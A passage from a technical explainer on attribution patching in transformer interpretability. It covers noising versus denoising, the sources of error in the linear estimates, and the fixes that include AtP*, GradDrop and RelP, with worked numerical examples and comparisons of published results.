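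The gradients can reproduce this pattern. Let n be 1 when the neuron receives "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and define p the same way for "Peace". Let the neuron's output be ReLU(n + p − 1), and let M equal that output. In the clean run, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 and the slope with respect to n is 1, so the estimated effect of removing "Nobel" is −1, which matches the exact effect. In the corrupted run, the sum is −1, where ReLU is flat, so the slope is 0 and the estimated effect of restoring "Nobel" alone is 0. The exact effect is also 0.

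According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND structures can arise in real transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures can arise when components do the same job in parallel or back one another up. Noising understates the importance of a main head that has backups. Denoising can show a large effect for each of several redundant components, even though the network could do without any one of them.

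How much the direction matters also depends on the inputs. In the AND example, if the corrupted input changes x and leaves y at 1, noising x has an effect of −1 and denoising it has an effect of +1, so both directions give the same ranking. Nanda similarly describes the heads that copy a name to the output, whose attention pattern depends on which name the sentence repeats and where the names appear. If the clean and corrupted inputs differ only in which name is repeated, the positions stay fixed and only one of these factors varies.

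Nanda considers the two directions nearly interchangeable for the John and Mary sentences, because the network performs the same task on both inputs. They are not interchangeable if a third person, Charlie, gives away the bag in the corrupted sentence. No name is repeated in that sentence, so the network cannot rule out either John or Mary, and it doesn't need the mechanism the experimenter wants to find.

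An experimenter can also take the gradient on a run they have already altered. Nanda suggests this for components that matter only in combination. If the experimenter knows all but one of the necessary components, they can patch the known ones into the corrupted run and use the gradient to find the missing one. In the AND example, setting y to 1 in the corrupted run raises the slope with respect to x from 0 to 1, so x gets its full score. The experimenter can extend a partly known circuit in the same way, by replacing everything outside it and using the gradients of that run to find the next component to add. Each change to the circuit requires a new forward and backward pass, but these again score all the remaining candidates.

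### What published work uses

Nanda's original version estimates denoising effects, but three later papers chose noising.

| Work | Run that supplies the gradient | Activation put in | Exact effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Corrupted | Clean | Denoising |
| Syed and colleagues | Clean | Corrupted | Noising, for connections |
| Kramár and colleagues | Clean | Corrupted | Noising |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clean | From the contrasting prompt | Noising |

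Nanda bases his preference on the exact experiment, where he regards finding that one activation is sufficient to restore an answer as much stronger evidence than finding that it merely matters. Kramár and colleagues chose noising because they were interested in automated circuit discovery, which starts from an intact network and replaces more and more of it. Syed and colleagues use their scores to prune the least important connections, so they too need to estimate the effect of removing something from a working network.

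Descriptions of the method do not always state the direction. Zhang and Wang introduce attribution patching as a linearization around a corrupted activation, which matches Nanda's version, but their derivation starts from an activation a "under one input" and replaces it with its counterpart under the other. The algebra is valid in either direction, but reproducing a particular score requires knowing which input supplied a.

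The direction may affect accuracy. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\*, their repaired version of attribution patching, in Pythia-12B on sentences of the John and Mary type. They compared each component's estimated rank with its rank by exact effect, and the agreement looked "notably worse" for denoising than for noising. They had no satisfactory explanation and left a fuller investigation to later work.

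Their inputs may be part of the reason. In the clean sentences one of two names is repeated, while the corrupted sentences contain three different names. The two runs are therefore in different situations, as in Nanda's example with Charlie, and the gradient from one may predict a large change better than the gradient from the other. In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, where both sentences repeat a name, denoising estimates for the outputs of individual heads were close to the exact effects. The two studies used different models and different versions of the method, so we can't tell from them whether the inputs explain the gap.

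Noising and denoising have different exact effects, so the worse score for denoising on Pythia-12B means that its effects were harder to estimate on that task. The result can't be used to choose between a and a′ for the same patch, so it is no reason to replace the corrupted run's gradient with the clean run's when estimating denoising effects.

The metric can also restrict the choice. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean predictions has a gradient of zero in the clean run, so every component scores zero there. Its gradient is usable in the corrupted run, where the predictions normally differ from the clean ones. An experimenter interested in denoising can therefore still use this metric.

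### Choosing a run and reporting it

The gradient should come from the run that will receive the patch, at the component's value before the patch. Whether to use noising or denoising depends on the purpose of the scores. Noising suits a search for everything that an existing behaviour depends on, such as the components that a preferred answer needs to keep its high reward. Denoising suits a search for single places where a change would be enough to produce the behaviour. *reward-lens* makes the same distinction for exact patching on reward models. It uses noising by default, with the preferred answer as the clean input, and recommends denoising to find components that can reverse the preference by themselves.

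When it is unclear whether the components work jointly or redundantly, computing both noising and denoising scores takes little computation. The two forward and two backward passes are equivalent to six forward passes, compared with four for one direction. A component with a large noising score and a small denoising score may be one part of an AND structure, and the reverse pattern may indicate redundancy. The scores should be reported in separate columns, because averaging them would hide both patterns. An estimate can also be small because the slope happens to be flat at the evaluation point, so the experimenter should confirm either pattern with exact patches before interpreting it.

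Exact checks have to patch in the same direction as the estimates. If the gradient came from the clean run, the check inserts corrupted activations into the clean run. Otherwise the estimate and the measurement could differ because they concern different interventions, and the experimenter would mistake that difference for an error of the linear approximation.

A report of attribution scores should state which input supplied the gradient, which input or average supplied the replacement, and the sign conventions for δ and the measured effect. If a score labelled as noising multiplies the corrupted run's gradient by corrupted minus clean activations, it is the denoising estimate with its sign reversed. *reward-lens* subtracts the patched reward from the clean reward, so a component whose replacement lowers the reward gets a positive number, whereas Δ as defined here would be negative. If the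 scores combine gradients from two runs, the report should also give the weights and say which exact effect, if any, the combination is meant to estimate.

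## How large the errors are and where they come from

The error of an attribution score is the exact effect minus the estimate, E = Δ − ∇M(a)·δ. Zhang and Wang divide it into a quadratic term and a remainder:

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

The quadratic term would be the whole error if M curved all the way from a to a + δ as it does at a. The remainder corrects for changes in the curvature along the way:

Φ(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H(a)]δ dt.

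As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves from its original value to its replacement. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃, the difference in square brackets is at most L₃t‖δ‖ in size. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, which gives the bound L₃‖δ‖³/6 from the previous section.

For M = a³ and a = 1, the parts are as follows:

| δ | Exact effect | Estimate | Quadratic term | Remainder |
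|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.375 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.016 |

Halving the patch halves the estimate but cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the remainder to an eighth, so the error falls from 37% of the exact effect to 21%.

Zhang and Wang tested the bound on attention heads, estimating L₃ from the Hessian at the start, middle and end of each patch. The remainder stayed within the bound in 82% of cases on GPT-2 small and in 95% on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The bound always holds with the true L₃, so in the other cases the three points probably missed the fastest change in curvature. On GPT-2 small, those cases cluster in the first layer. The median L₃ falls from 0.065 there to 0.0001 in the last layer, which has little of the network after it to make the effect nonlinear.

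### Saturation

A function saturates where its graph is nearly flat. Attention weights, which determine how much a head reads from each position, saturate near 0 and 1. The head scores each position by comparing its query with that position's key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, the weight on its position follows a sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

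Suppose such a weight is M = σ(a), and a patch moves a from −6 to 2. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.881, so the exact effect is 0.878. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at −6, which is only 0.0025, by δ = 8. This gives an estimate of 0.020, which misses 98% of the effect. Using the slope at 2 instead would give 0.840.

The quadratic term at −6 is only 0.079, which leaves 0.780 for the remainder. The bound is too loose to help, because even the smallest L₃ that fits this path, about 0.0205, gives 1.75, and a sigmoid can never change by more than 1. A Taylor expansion uses only M's behavior near a, and near −6 almost nothing indicates the steep rise further along.

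The reverse patch, from 2 to −6, has an exact effect of −0.878 and an estimated effect of −0.840, so the estimate is good in this direction but nearly useless in the other. According to Nanda, the estimate generally misses the effect when a patch moves an activation out of a flat region, and tends to overstate it when a patch moves an activation into one. He considers overstating an effect less harmful than missing one, because nobody tests a component with a low score.

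GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, is flat for strongly negative inputs. ReLU is an extreme case because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. A patch that crosses the kink can produce a large error even when the gradient and the quadratic term are both zero.

The problem is older than attribution patching. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) illustrates it with a network that computes y = 2x and then z = min(y, 1). (The paper prints a maximum, but its description only fits a minimum.) At x = 1, y is 2 and z is 1. Setting y to 0 would lower z to 0, but the gradient of z with respect to y is zero at y = 2, so gradient times activation gives y no importance.

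Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B when they compared a prompt about the country of Barcelona with one about Beijing. Many keys and queries had large exact effects but ranked low by estimated effect, and patching them often changed an attention weight substantially. Most of these false negatives disappeared when the researchers recalculated the softmax exactly, a fix described in the next section. This is good evidence that the softmax caused them, at least on this prompt pair.

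### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect M both directly and through later components. When the two effects have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a moderate error in one can be large relative to the total. Suppose the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 0.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but 25% too high for the indirect one, the estimated total is −1 + 1 = 0, and the component appears to have no effect.

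The near-cancellation adds no curvature of its own. It makes the total small, so that an ordinary error is large by comparison.

Kramár and colleagues tested this explanation on the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranks improved most when the cancellation was disrupted. They divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect is −11.2 times the total, so overstating the indirect effect by 9% would bring the estimated total to zero. The third neuron has no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain its low estimate, though its indirect effects might have offset one another.

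This kind of error varies from one input pair to the next, so averaging over many pairs reduces it, as Kramár and colleagues find. But errors from saturation can remain after averaging if the same attention weight is near zero in every clean run.

Cancellation can also make an estimate too large. In GPT-2 small, backup heads change their attention when a patch disables a main head. According to Nanda, their nonlinear responses roughly cancel the effect of the full patch but not of a partial one, so the exact effect is small even though the slope at the start may be steep. Nanda considers this false positive useful because it reveals a head whose loss the network can compensate for.

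### Layer normalization

Before an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, most transformers rescale the vector to a fixed length. This step, layer normalization, also subtracts the vector's mean, which is a linear operation and causes no error. The rescaling is nonlinear. If v is the vector and u = v/‖v‖ its direction, then to first order a small change δ alters the rescaled vector by

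(δ − (u·δ)u) / ‖v‖.

The subtraction removes the part of δ that is parallel to v. This is correct for a small change, since making a vector slightly longer or shorter has no effect after rescaling. But it can be badly wrong when the patch replaces the vector with one that points in a different direction.

Suppose a two-dimensional vector v is rescaled to length 1, and M is the first coordinate of the rescaled vector. If the patch changes v from (1, 0) to (0, 1), M falls from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the patch difference, (−1, 1), by the gradient of M at (1, 0). The −1 contributes nothing because it is parallel to v, and rescaling cancels small changes in that direction. The 1 contributes nothing because M has a slope of zero in the second coordinate. The estimate is therefore 0, even though the patch removes everything M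 depended on.

The estimate is accurate when the patch is small and at right angles to v. Suppose the patch changes v from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and M is the second coordinate of the rescaled vector. The exact effect is 0.0995 and the estimate is 0.1, an error of half a percent. A single head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, and unrelated vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Nanda therefore expects layer normalization to matter little for heads but to ruin the estimate for the whole stream. Kramár and colleagues add that the original and replacement streams probably have similar lengths but different directions, as in the first example.

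### Large patches

Replacing the residual stream at one position changes the token's initial vector and every earlier layer's contribution at once. If δ is the sum of parts δ₁, …, δₙ, the quadratic term becomes

½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ.

The first sum holds the parts' own curvature and the second their interactions, whose number grows roughly with the square of n.

The AND gate from the previous section, M = xy, shows how the estimate can be wrong. Suppose one component carries both x and y, and a patch changes both from 1 to 0. M falls from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. Both slopes are 1 at the start, so the estimate is −1 − 1 = −2. It counts the loss twice because setting either input to 0 would be enough to reduce M to 0. In the reverse patch, from 0 to 1, both slopes are 0 at the start, so the estimate is 0, but the exact effect is 1.

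The estimates for x and y as separate components had no error. Patching x alone leaves y unchanged, so the exact effect of the patch doesn't include the interaction between them. Attribution patching is more accurate for small components partly because their exact effects leave out the part of the network's behaviour that a linear method can't represent.

Whether a patch is large depends on the model as well as on δ. In Zhang and Wang's test of the bound, the median length of δ was 4.81 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 on GPT-2 small, yet the bound held more often on Gemma-2-2B. Within one model, the length of δ is a better guide to the error. On Pythia-1B, the median error was about 13% when the replacement was zero or came from another prompt. It was 43% in a run that replaced a token with a random one and produced unusually large patch differences, although that run included only 320 measurements.

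### The sizes of the errors in real networks

In an early test on image recognition, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed one filter at a time for 100 images. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. They compared the drop in the network's score with gradient times activation and found a correlation of 0.92. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing filters one by one is much like taking a gradient. The correlation would also be just as high if every estimate were too small by the same factor.

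In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for head outputs, for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most layers. They were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Nanda had expected the estimates for the residual stream to be good near the end of the network, where almost all the remaining computation is linear, and he attributes their inaccuracy to layer normalization.

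His explanation for the first MLP block is that it works like a second embedding, the table that assigns each token its initial vector. Later layers use the block's output to identify the token. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the points between two tokens' vectors may not represent anything, and the slope at one vector is a poor predictor of the effect of switching to the other.

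Nanda's evidence consists of scatter plots for one model and one task. Kramár and colleagues tested more models, but they compared ranks and give no evidence on how close the estimated sizes are. Zhang and Wang measured the sizes in models from five families, ranging from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. These are their median relative errors for different kinds of component:

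| Component | Models | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4 | 4.1–7.4% |
| Neurons after the activation function | 2 | 4.3–6.2% |
| Neurons before the activation function | 3 | 32.8–35.4% |
| Residual stream | 2 | 42.1–45.4% |
| Whole MLP blocks | 1 | 45.6% |

The figures for heads and the residual stream agree with Nanda's plots. The figure for MLP blocks looks worse than his result, but it comes from a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and different prompts.

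Medians describe typical components, most of which hardly affect the output. Zhang and Wang's main measure, the top-5 relative error, covers only the five heads with the largest exact effects. It is the mean absolute error of the estimates for those five heads, divided by the range of exact effects across all heads. For example, if the exact effects run from −0.2 to 0.8, the range is 1, so an average error of 0.15 on the five heads gives a top-5 relative error of 15%.

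They used three tasks, with the log-probability of the correct next token as M. The first is the John and Mary task. In Greater-Than, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17", with two digits in place of XX, and should continue with a later year. The third task is completing factual statements. In the last two, a random token replaces one token near the start. The errors of uncorrected attribution patching were:

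| Model | John and Mary | Greater-Than | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The lowest figure, 7.4%, should be treated with caution because Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens, which makes it incompatible with the task. Zhang and Wang omit most other methods for that entry for this reason. The other errors don't clearly rise or fall with model size. They depend more on the task, and are largest on facts for every model tested on them. The facts task uses random tokens, which can change the input more than a swapped name does. This may contribute to the larger errors, but Greater-Than also uses random tokens and has smaller errors.

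On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median head has an error of 4.1%, while the error for the five heads with the largest exact effects is 68.7%. Heads with large effects tend to undergo large changes, for which a linear estimate is least reliable. Selecting heads by exact effect also favours those whose effects the estimate understates. Estimates that prove accurate on randomly chosen heads could therefore still be poor for the heads that matter most.

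The errors also affect how heads are ranked. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, the estimated and exact rankings of all heads have a Kendall correlation of 0.72, so about 86% of pairs of heads are in the right order. But attribution patching found only 47% of the top five heads. It found 31% on Pythia-410M and 88% on GPT-2 small with the John and Mary sentences.

This can mislead someone looking for a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) has an exact effect of 0.765 on the John and Mary sentences, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Its estimated effect is 0.174, less than a quarter of the exact value, which ranks it 27th. An experimenter who tested only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would miss it. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching tends to understate the effects of heads like this one, which have large activations in the clean run and therefore large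 patch differences.

### Curvature in the component and after it

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network's response after the component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence comes from neurons scored before the activation function, where they compared the curvature of that function, f″(z), with the curvature of M with respect to z, the neuron's summed input. The curvature of M was 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″(z) alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

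The conclusion is too broad for these neurons. Write M = g(f(z)), where g stands for everything after the neuron. The chain rule gives

M″ = g″(f(z)) f′(z)² + g′(f(z)) f″(z).

The first term is the downstream curvature, and the second is the neuron's own curvature, f″, multiplied by the downstream slope, g′. This slope differs between neurons in size and sign, but Zhang and Wang's comparison uses f″ without g′. The correlation could therefore be low even if the second term made up most of M″.

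Their measurements suggest that the error comes mainly from the neuron's own activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error is 35.4% for neurons scored before the activation function and 6.2% for neurons scored after it. An exact patch has the same effect in both places, so the activation function must account for most of the difference. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, with the logit of the right answer as M, they still found an error of 33%, even though the only nonlinearity after the activation function is the final normalization, on which a single neuron has little influence.

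The error in estimating the importance of an attention head's output comes entirely from nonlinearities later in the network, because the output feeds straight into a linear step. Keys and queries feed straight into the softmax, which can saturate and introduce error of its own. Scoring neurons after the activation function avoids the error that function would introduce, but attention heads have no fix that simple.

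The choice of metric mattered less. For the same last-layer neurons, the error was 38.9% with the logit difference and 40.9% with the log-probability.

### A score for doubtful estimates

Since the quadratic term can be computed without an exact patch, Zhang and Wang use it to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|),

the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the estimate. Despite its name, a high score means low reliability. At R = 0.1 the quadratic term would change the estimate by 10%, and at R = 1 it could double the estimate or cancel it. If the estimate is zero, they set R to infinity, so the component always gets flagged. A later section explains how to compute δᵀHδ and use it as a correction.

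When the remainder is small, R is close to the ratio of the error to the estimate. For L4H11, R is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend, so it correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. But the actual error is 3.4 times the estimate. R understates it because the quadratic term accounts for only 0.23 of the missing 0.59.

R can also be zero when the error is large. Suppose M = σ(a) and a patch moves a from 0 to 4. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25 and its second derivative is zero, so R = 0. The estimate is 0.25 × 4 = 1, more than twice the exact effect of 0.48. R misses this error because it depends on the curvature at the starting point, and the curve flattens only later.

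Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting a relative error above 50% as a failure. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen success, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, or about 1,440. About 520 of these were failures, a precision of 36%. The score missed about 65 other failures, so its recall was 89%.

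These figures imply that the score also flagged 31% of the successes. A yes-or-no test with this performance would have an AUC of 0.79, higher than the 0.70 for the full score. So either the score orders components worse than chance within the flagged and unflagged groups, or the figures don't all describe the same data. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. Experimenters should therefore check the threshold against some exact patches on their own task.

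Zhang and Wang also sorted the components into quarters, once by the length of δ and once by the size of the exact effect, and calculated the AUC within each quarter. They report AUCs above 0.97 in the upper three quarters for all the models they evaluated. The AUC of 0.70 includes the lowest quarter and also compares components from different quarters.

Both results can be true if failures are concentrated in the lowest quarter. Suppose 16 of 100 components are failures and 12 of those are in the lowest quarter. Then 79% of comparisons between a failure and a success involve at least one component from that quarter. If the score gets 63% of those comparisons right and 97% of the rest, the overall AUC is 0.70.

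Such a concentration is plausible because relative errors are unstable when effects are tiny. An estimate of 0.0002 for an effect of 0.0001 has an error of 100%, but that error rarely matters to someone looking for important components. For effects near zero, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute error instead. The experimenter knows the length of every δ in advance and can set the smallest patches aside, but sorting by exact effect requires the measurements that the score is meant to replace.

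## Repairing the gradient where it is known to mislead

Some errors in attribution patching come from particular operations, such as the softmax in an attention head or the rescaling in layer normalization. The experimenter can repair these errors by changing how the backward pass treats the operation, or by replacing its linear approximation with an exact calculation. Either way, the experimenter still takes the gradient at the activation from the original run.

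### Recomputing the softmax

Patching a query or a key affects M only through the head's attention weights. The query-key fix of Kramár and colleagues calculates the new weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to what follows:

Δ ≈ Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) ∂M/∂wₖ.

Here wₖ is the weight on position k in the clean run, and w′ₖ is its weight after the patch. The slopes come from the ordinary backward pass. A query affects the weights only at its own position, but a key affects them at every position that reads from it, so the experimenter adds up the sums for all those positions.

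Suppose a head reads from two positions and a patch replaces the key at the second:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 6 | 0 |
| Score after the patch | 6 | 8 |
| Clean weight | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Weight after the patch | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Slope of M in the weight | 1 | 3 |

The fix gives −0.878 × 1 + 0.878 × 3 = 1.757, which is the exact effect if M is linear in the weights. The ordinary estimate multiplies the slope of M with respect to the second score by the change of 8. Because the softmax is saturated, that slope is only 0.0025 × (3 − 1) = 0.0049, so the estimate is 0.039.

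The slope of M with respect to an attention weight is the dot product of the value vector at that position and the gradient at the head's output. For a query, the formula therefore equals that gradient times the exact change in the head's output, so only nonlinearities after the head can still cause an error. This is the same remedy as scoring a neuron after its activation function.

The calculation takes little compute for queries because each row of the table of attention weights depends on one query. Combining all the corrupted queries with the clean keys therefore gives every patched row in one attention computation. Keys are harder because a new key changes one score in many rows, and the softmax then changes every weight in those rows. Recomputing the whole table for each of T keys takes work proportional to T³.

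Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using the fact that the other weights in a row keep their proportions to one another. The new weight on position t is

w′ₜ = σ(log(wₜ / (1 − wₜ)) + change in score),

and all the other weights in the row shrink or grow by the same factor. In the example, the logarithm is −6, adding 8 gives 2, and σ(2) = 0.881. On a text of 1,024 tokens, the shortcut takes about a thousandth of the work. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes, which brings the total per input pair from the equivalent of four forward passes to less than six.

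The fix removed most of the false negatives among queries and keys on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, and it also helped when the researchers averaged over 120 input pairs. But it changes only the scores of queries and keys. If an early head determines a later head's query, the early head's score still depends on the slope of the later head's softmax, so saturation there can hide the early head's effect.

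### Blocking one layer at a time

GradDrop, also from Kramár and colleagues, addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects by blocking one layer at a time in the backward pass. The gradient still flows along the residual stream but not through the blocked layer, as if that layer's output stayed at its clean value. This removes effects that pass through the layer from the estimate and reveals any effects they were cancelling.

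In a network with L layers, the score is

(1 / (L − 1)) Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|.

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. A component with only a direct effect therefore keeps the size of its ordinary score.

A component in layer 3 of a 12-layer network might have a direct effect of −1 and an effect of 0.8 through layer 8, so its exact effect is −0.2. The gradient overstates the effect through layer 8 as 1.

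| Blocked layer | Direct part | Part through layer 8 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 8 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Any other layer | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Only one blocked layer gives a nonzero estimate, so the score is 1/11, or 0.09. This is less than half the exact effect, and with 48 layers the score would be 0.02. GradDrop can move such a component up the list of candidates for exact testing, but its score measures the effect's size poorly. The score also has no sign, so it can't show whether a component raises or lowers a reward.

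If the two effects really were −1 and 1, the component would get the same score of 0.09 even though patching it would change nothing. An exact patch would reveal this false positive. Kramár and colleagues argue that large overestimates should be rare, because the effects along separate paths would have to be much larger than the total effect.

GradDrop adds L backward passes to the ordinary procedure. For GPT-2 small, this raises the total from the equivalent of 4 forward passes to 28, compared with 146 for patching every head exactly. Blocking a layer leaves the gradients above it unchanged, so reusing them reduces the extra work to (L + 1)/2 backward passes, or 6.5 for this model.

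Averaging over inputs provides much of the same benefit without the extra passes. Suppose a component's true effects are the same on four input pairs, but the estimates of the part through layer 8 are 1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. The ordinary totals are 0, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, and their average size is 0.2. Someone using only the first pair would miss the component, but the average over all four is not zero. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging reduced GradDrop's advantage for this reason.

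AtP\* combines GradDrop with the query-key fix. "AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" recommends this full method for a single input pair. For averages over many pairs, the paper recommends the query-key fix alone for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. This is weak evidence about the original method because they had to write their own implementation, which may differ from it. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient from components that move into a different region of their activation function. They also list the same compute for AtP\* as for ordinary attribution patching, although the original method needs one backward pass per layer.

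### Treating the normalization factor as constant

For large patches, Nanda suggested holding the denominator in layer normalization, the length of the residual stream v, fixed in the backward pass. A patch that adds δ to v then changes the rescaled vector by δ/‖v‖ to first order, including the part parallel to v that the ordinary gradient removes. This fix takes one line of code and no extra passes.

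Let M be the first coordinate of the rescaled vector. The repair helps with the first of these patches and makes the other two estimates worse:

| Patch to v | Exact effect | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) → (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 4) → (3, 0) | 0.4 | 0.384 | 0 |

The first patch rotates the vector without changing its length, so the original denominator is still correct. The second changes only the length, which normalization cancels. The third removes a component that contributes nothing directly to the first coordinate, but removing it shortens the vector from 5 to 3, so normalization enlarges everything that remains. This enlargement is a real effect of the patch. The ordinary gradient captures most of it, whereas holding the denominator constant leaves it out.

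Kramár and colleagues analysed a model that consists only of this rescaling. If v′ is the patched vector, the rescaled vector that the fixed denominator predicts is wrong by

|‖v′‖ / ‖v‖ − 1|,

so the prediction is exact whenever the patch preserves the length. They found that fixing the denominator gives the smaller error if the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, except when the patch also makes the component along v longer. That exception can only arise when the patched vector is more than twice as long as the original. At smaller angles the repair often hurts. If v = (1, 0) and v′ = (1.1, 0.1), the error is 0.105 with the fixed denominator and 0.010 with the ordinary gradient.

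The repair is therefore promising for the whole residual stream, where the two inputs may give vectors of similar length but different direction. It should usually be left out for single heads and neurons, because patching them barely changes the stream's direction. Kramár and colleagues did not test the repair on a real model.

### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, fixed the denominator on eight language models, together with other changes to the backward pass. Their method, relevance patching, starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output by distributing it among the network's activations. Its rules aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer, so that the activations of each layer, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to the output. RelP multiplies these coefficients by δ instead:

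Δ ≈ ρ·δ,

where ρ takes the place of the gradient. In practice, ρ comes from an ordinary backward pass in which the software treats certain quantities as constants.

| Operation | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Denominator changes with the input | Denominator is constant |
| Activation function x·g(x), such as GELU | g(x) + x·g′(x) | g(x) |
| Product of two activations in a gated MLP | Full slope for each factor | Half the slope for each factor |
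| Linear step | Weights | Weights |
| Softmax in attention | Slope of the softmax | Slope of the softmax |

The framework also has a rule that treats attention weights as constants, but Jafari and colleagues did not use it. RelP therefore does not correct the gradient through a saturated softmax.

The rule for activation functions replaces the tangent with a line from the origin to the current point. For GELU at x = 2, the line's slope is 0.977 and the tangent's is 1.085. If a patch sets x to zero, the output falls by 1.954. The line predicts this fall exactly, while the tangent gives 2.170.

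The line is less useful for other replacements. If x goes from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2, but the line predicts a rise of 0.09 and the tangent predicts a fall of 0.34. Neither slope depends on the replacement, so neither accounts for the patch moving the neuron out of its flat region.

When one patch changes both factors of a product, the gradient estimate counts the effect twice, and halving the product's slope corrects this. For example, if the patch changes both factors of M = xy from 1 to 0, halving changes the estimate from −2 to −1, which is the exact change in M.

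Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of John and Mary sentences in which the corrupted version exchanges the two roles. They used the difference between two logits as the metric and measured the Pearson correlation of the scores with the exact effects. Each cell gives the correlation for the ordinary gradient, followed by the correlation for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
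|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
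| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP agrees with exact patching more closely than ordinary attribution patching does in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The gains are largest for the residual stream and the MLP outputs, where attribution patching is weakest. They are mostly small for attention outputs, because attribution patching already gave good estimates there in six of the eight models. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP is better in every comparison but still far from accurate.

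A Pearson correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates have the right size, and a few extreme values can dominate it. The poor gradient estimate for the first MLP block of GPT-2 small may by itself explain much of the low correlation of 0.20.

The results also don't show which of RelP's rules produces the gains, because Jafari and colleagues didn't report results for each rule separately. The GPT-2 models have no gated MLPs, so for them RelP differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats normalization and the activation function. The gains for the residual stream are consistent with Nanda's suggestion to hold the normalization denominator constant.

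RelP takes no more passes than ordinary attribution patching, but it requires choosing rules that suit the architecture. The choice of method can change the conclusions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared RelP with a method that averages gradients over several points and found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between their component scores. This comparison doesn't show which is closer to the exact effects.

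### Gradients for joint effects

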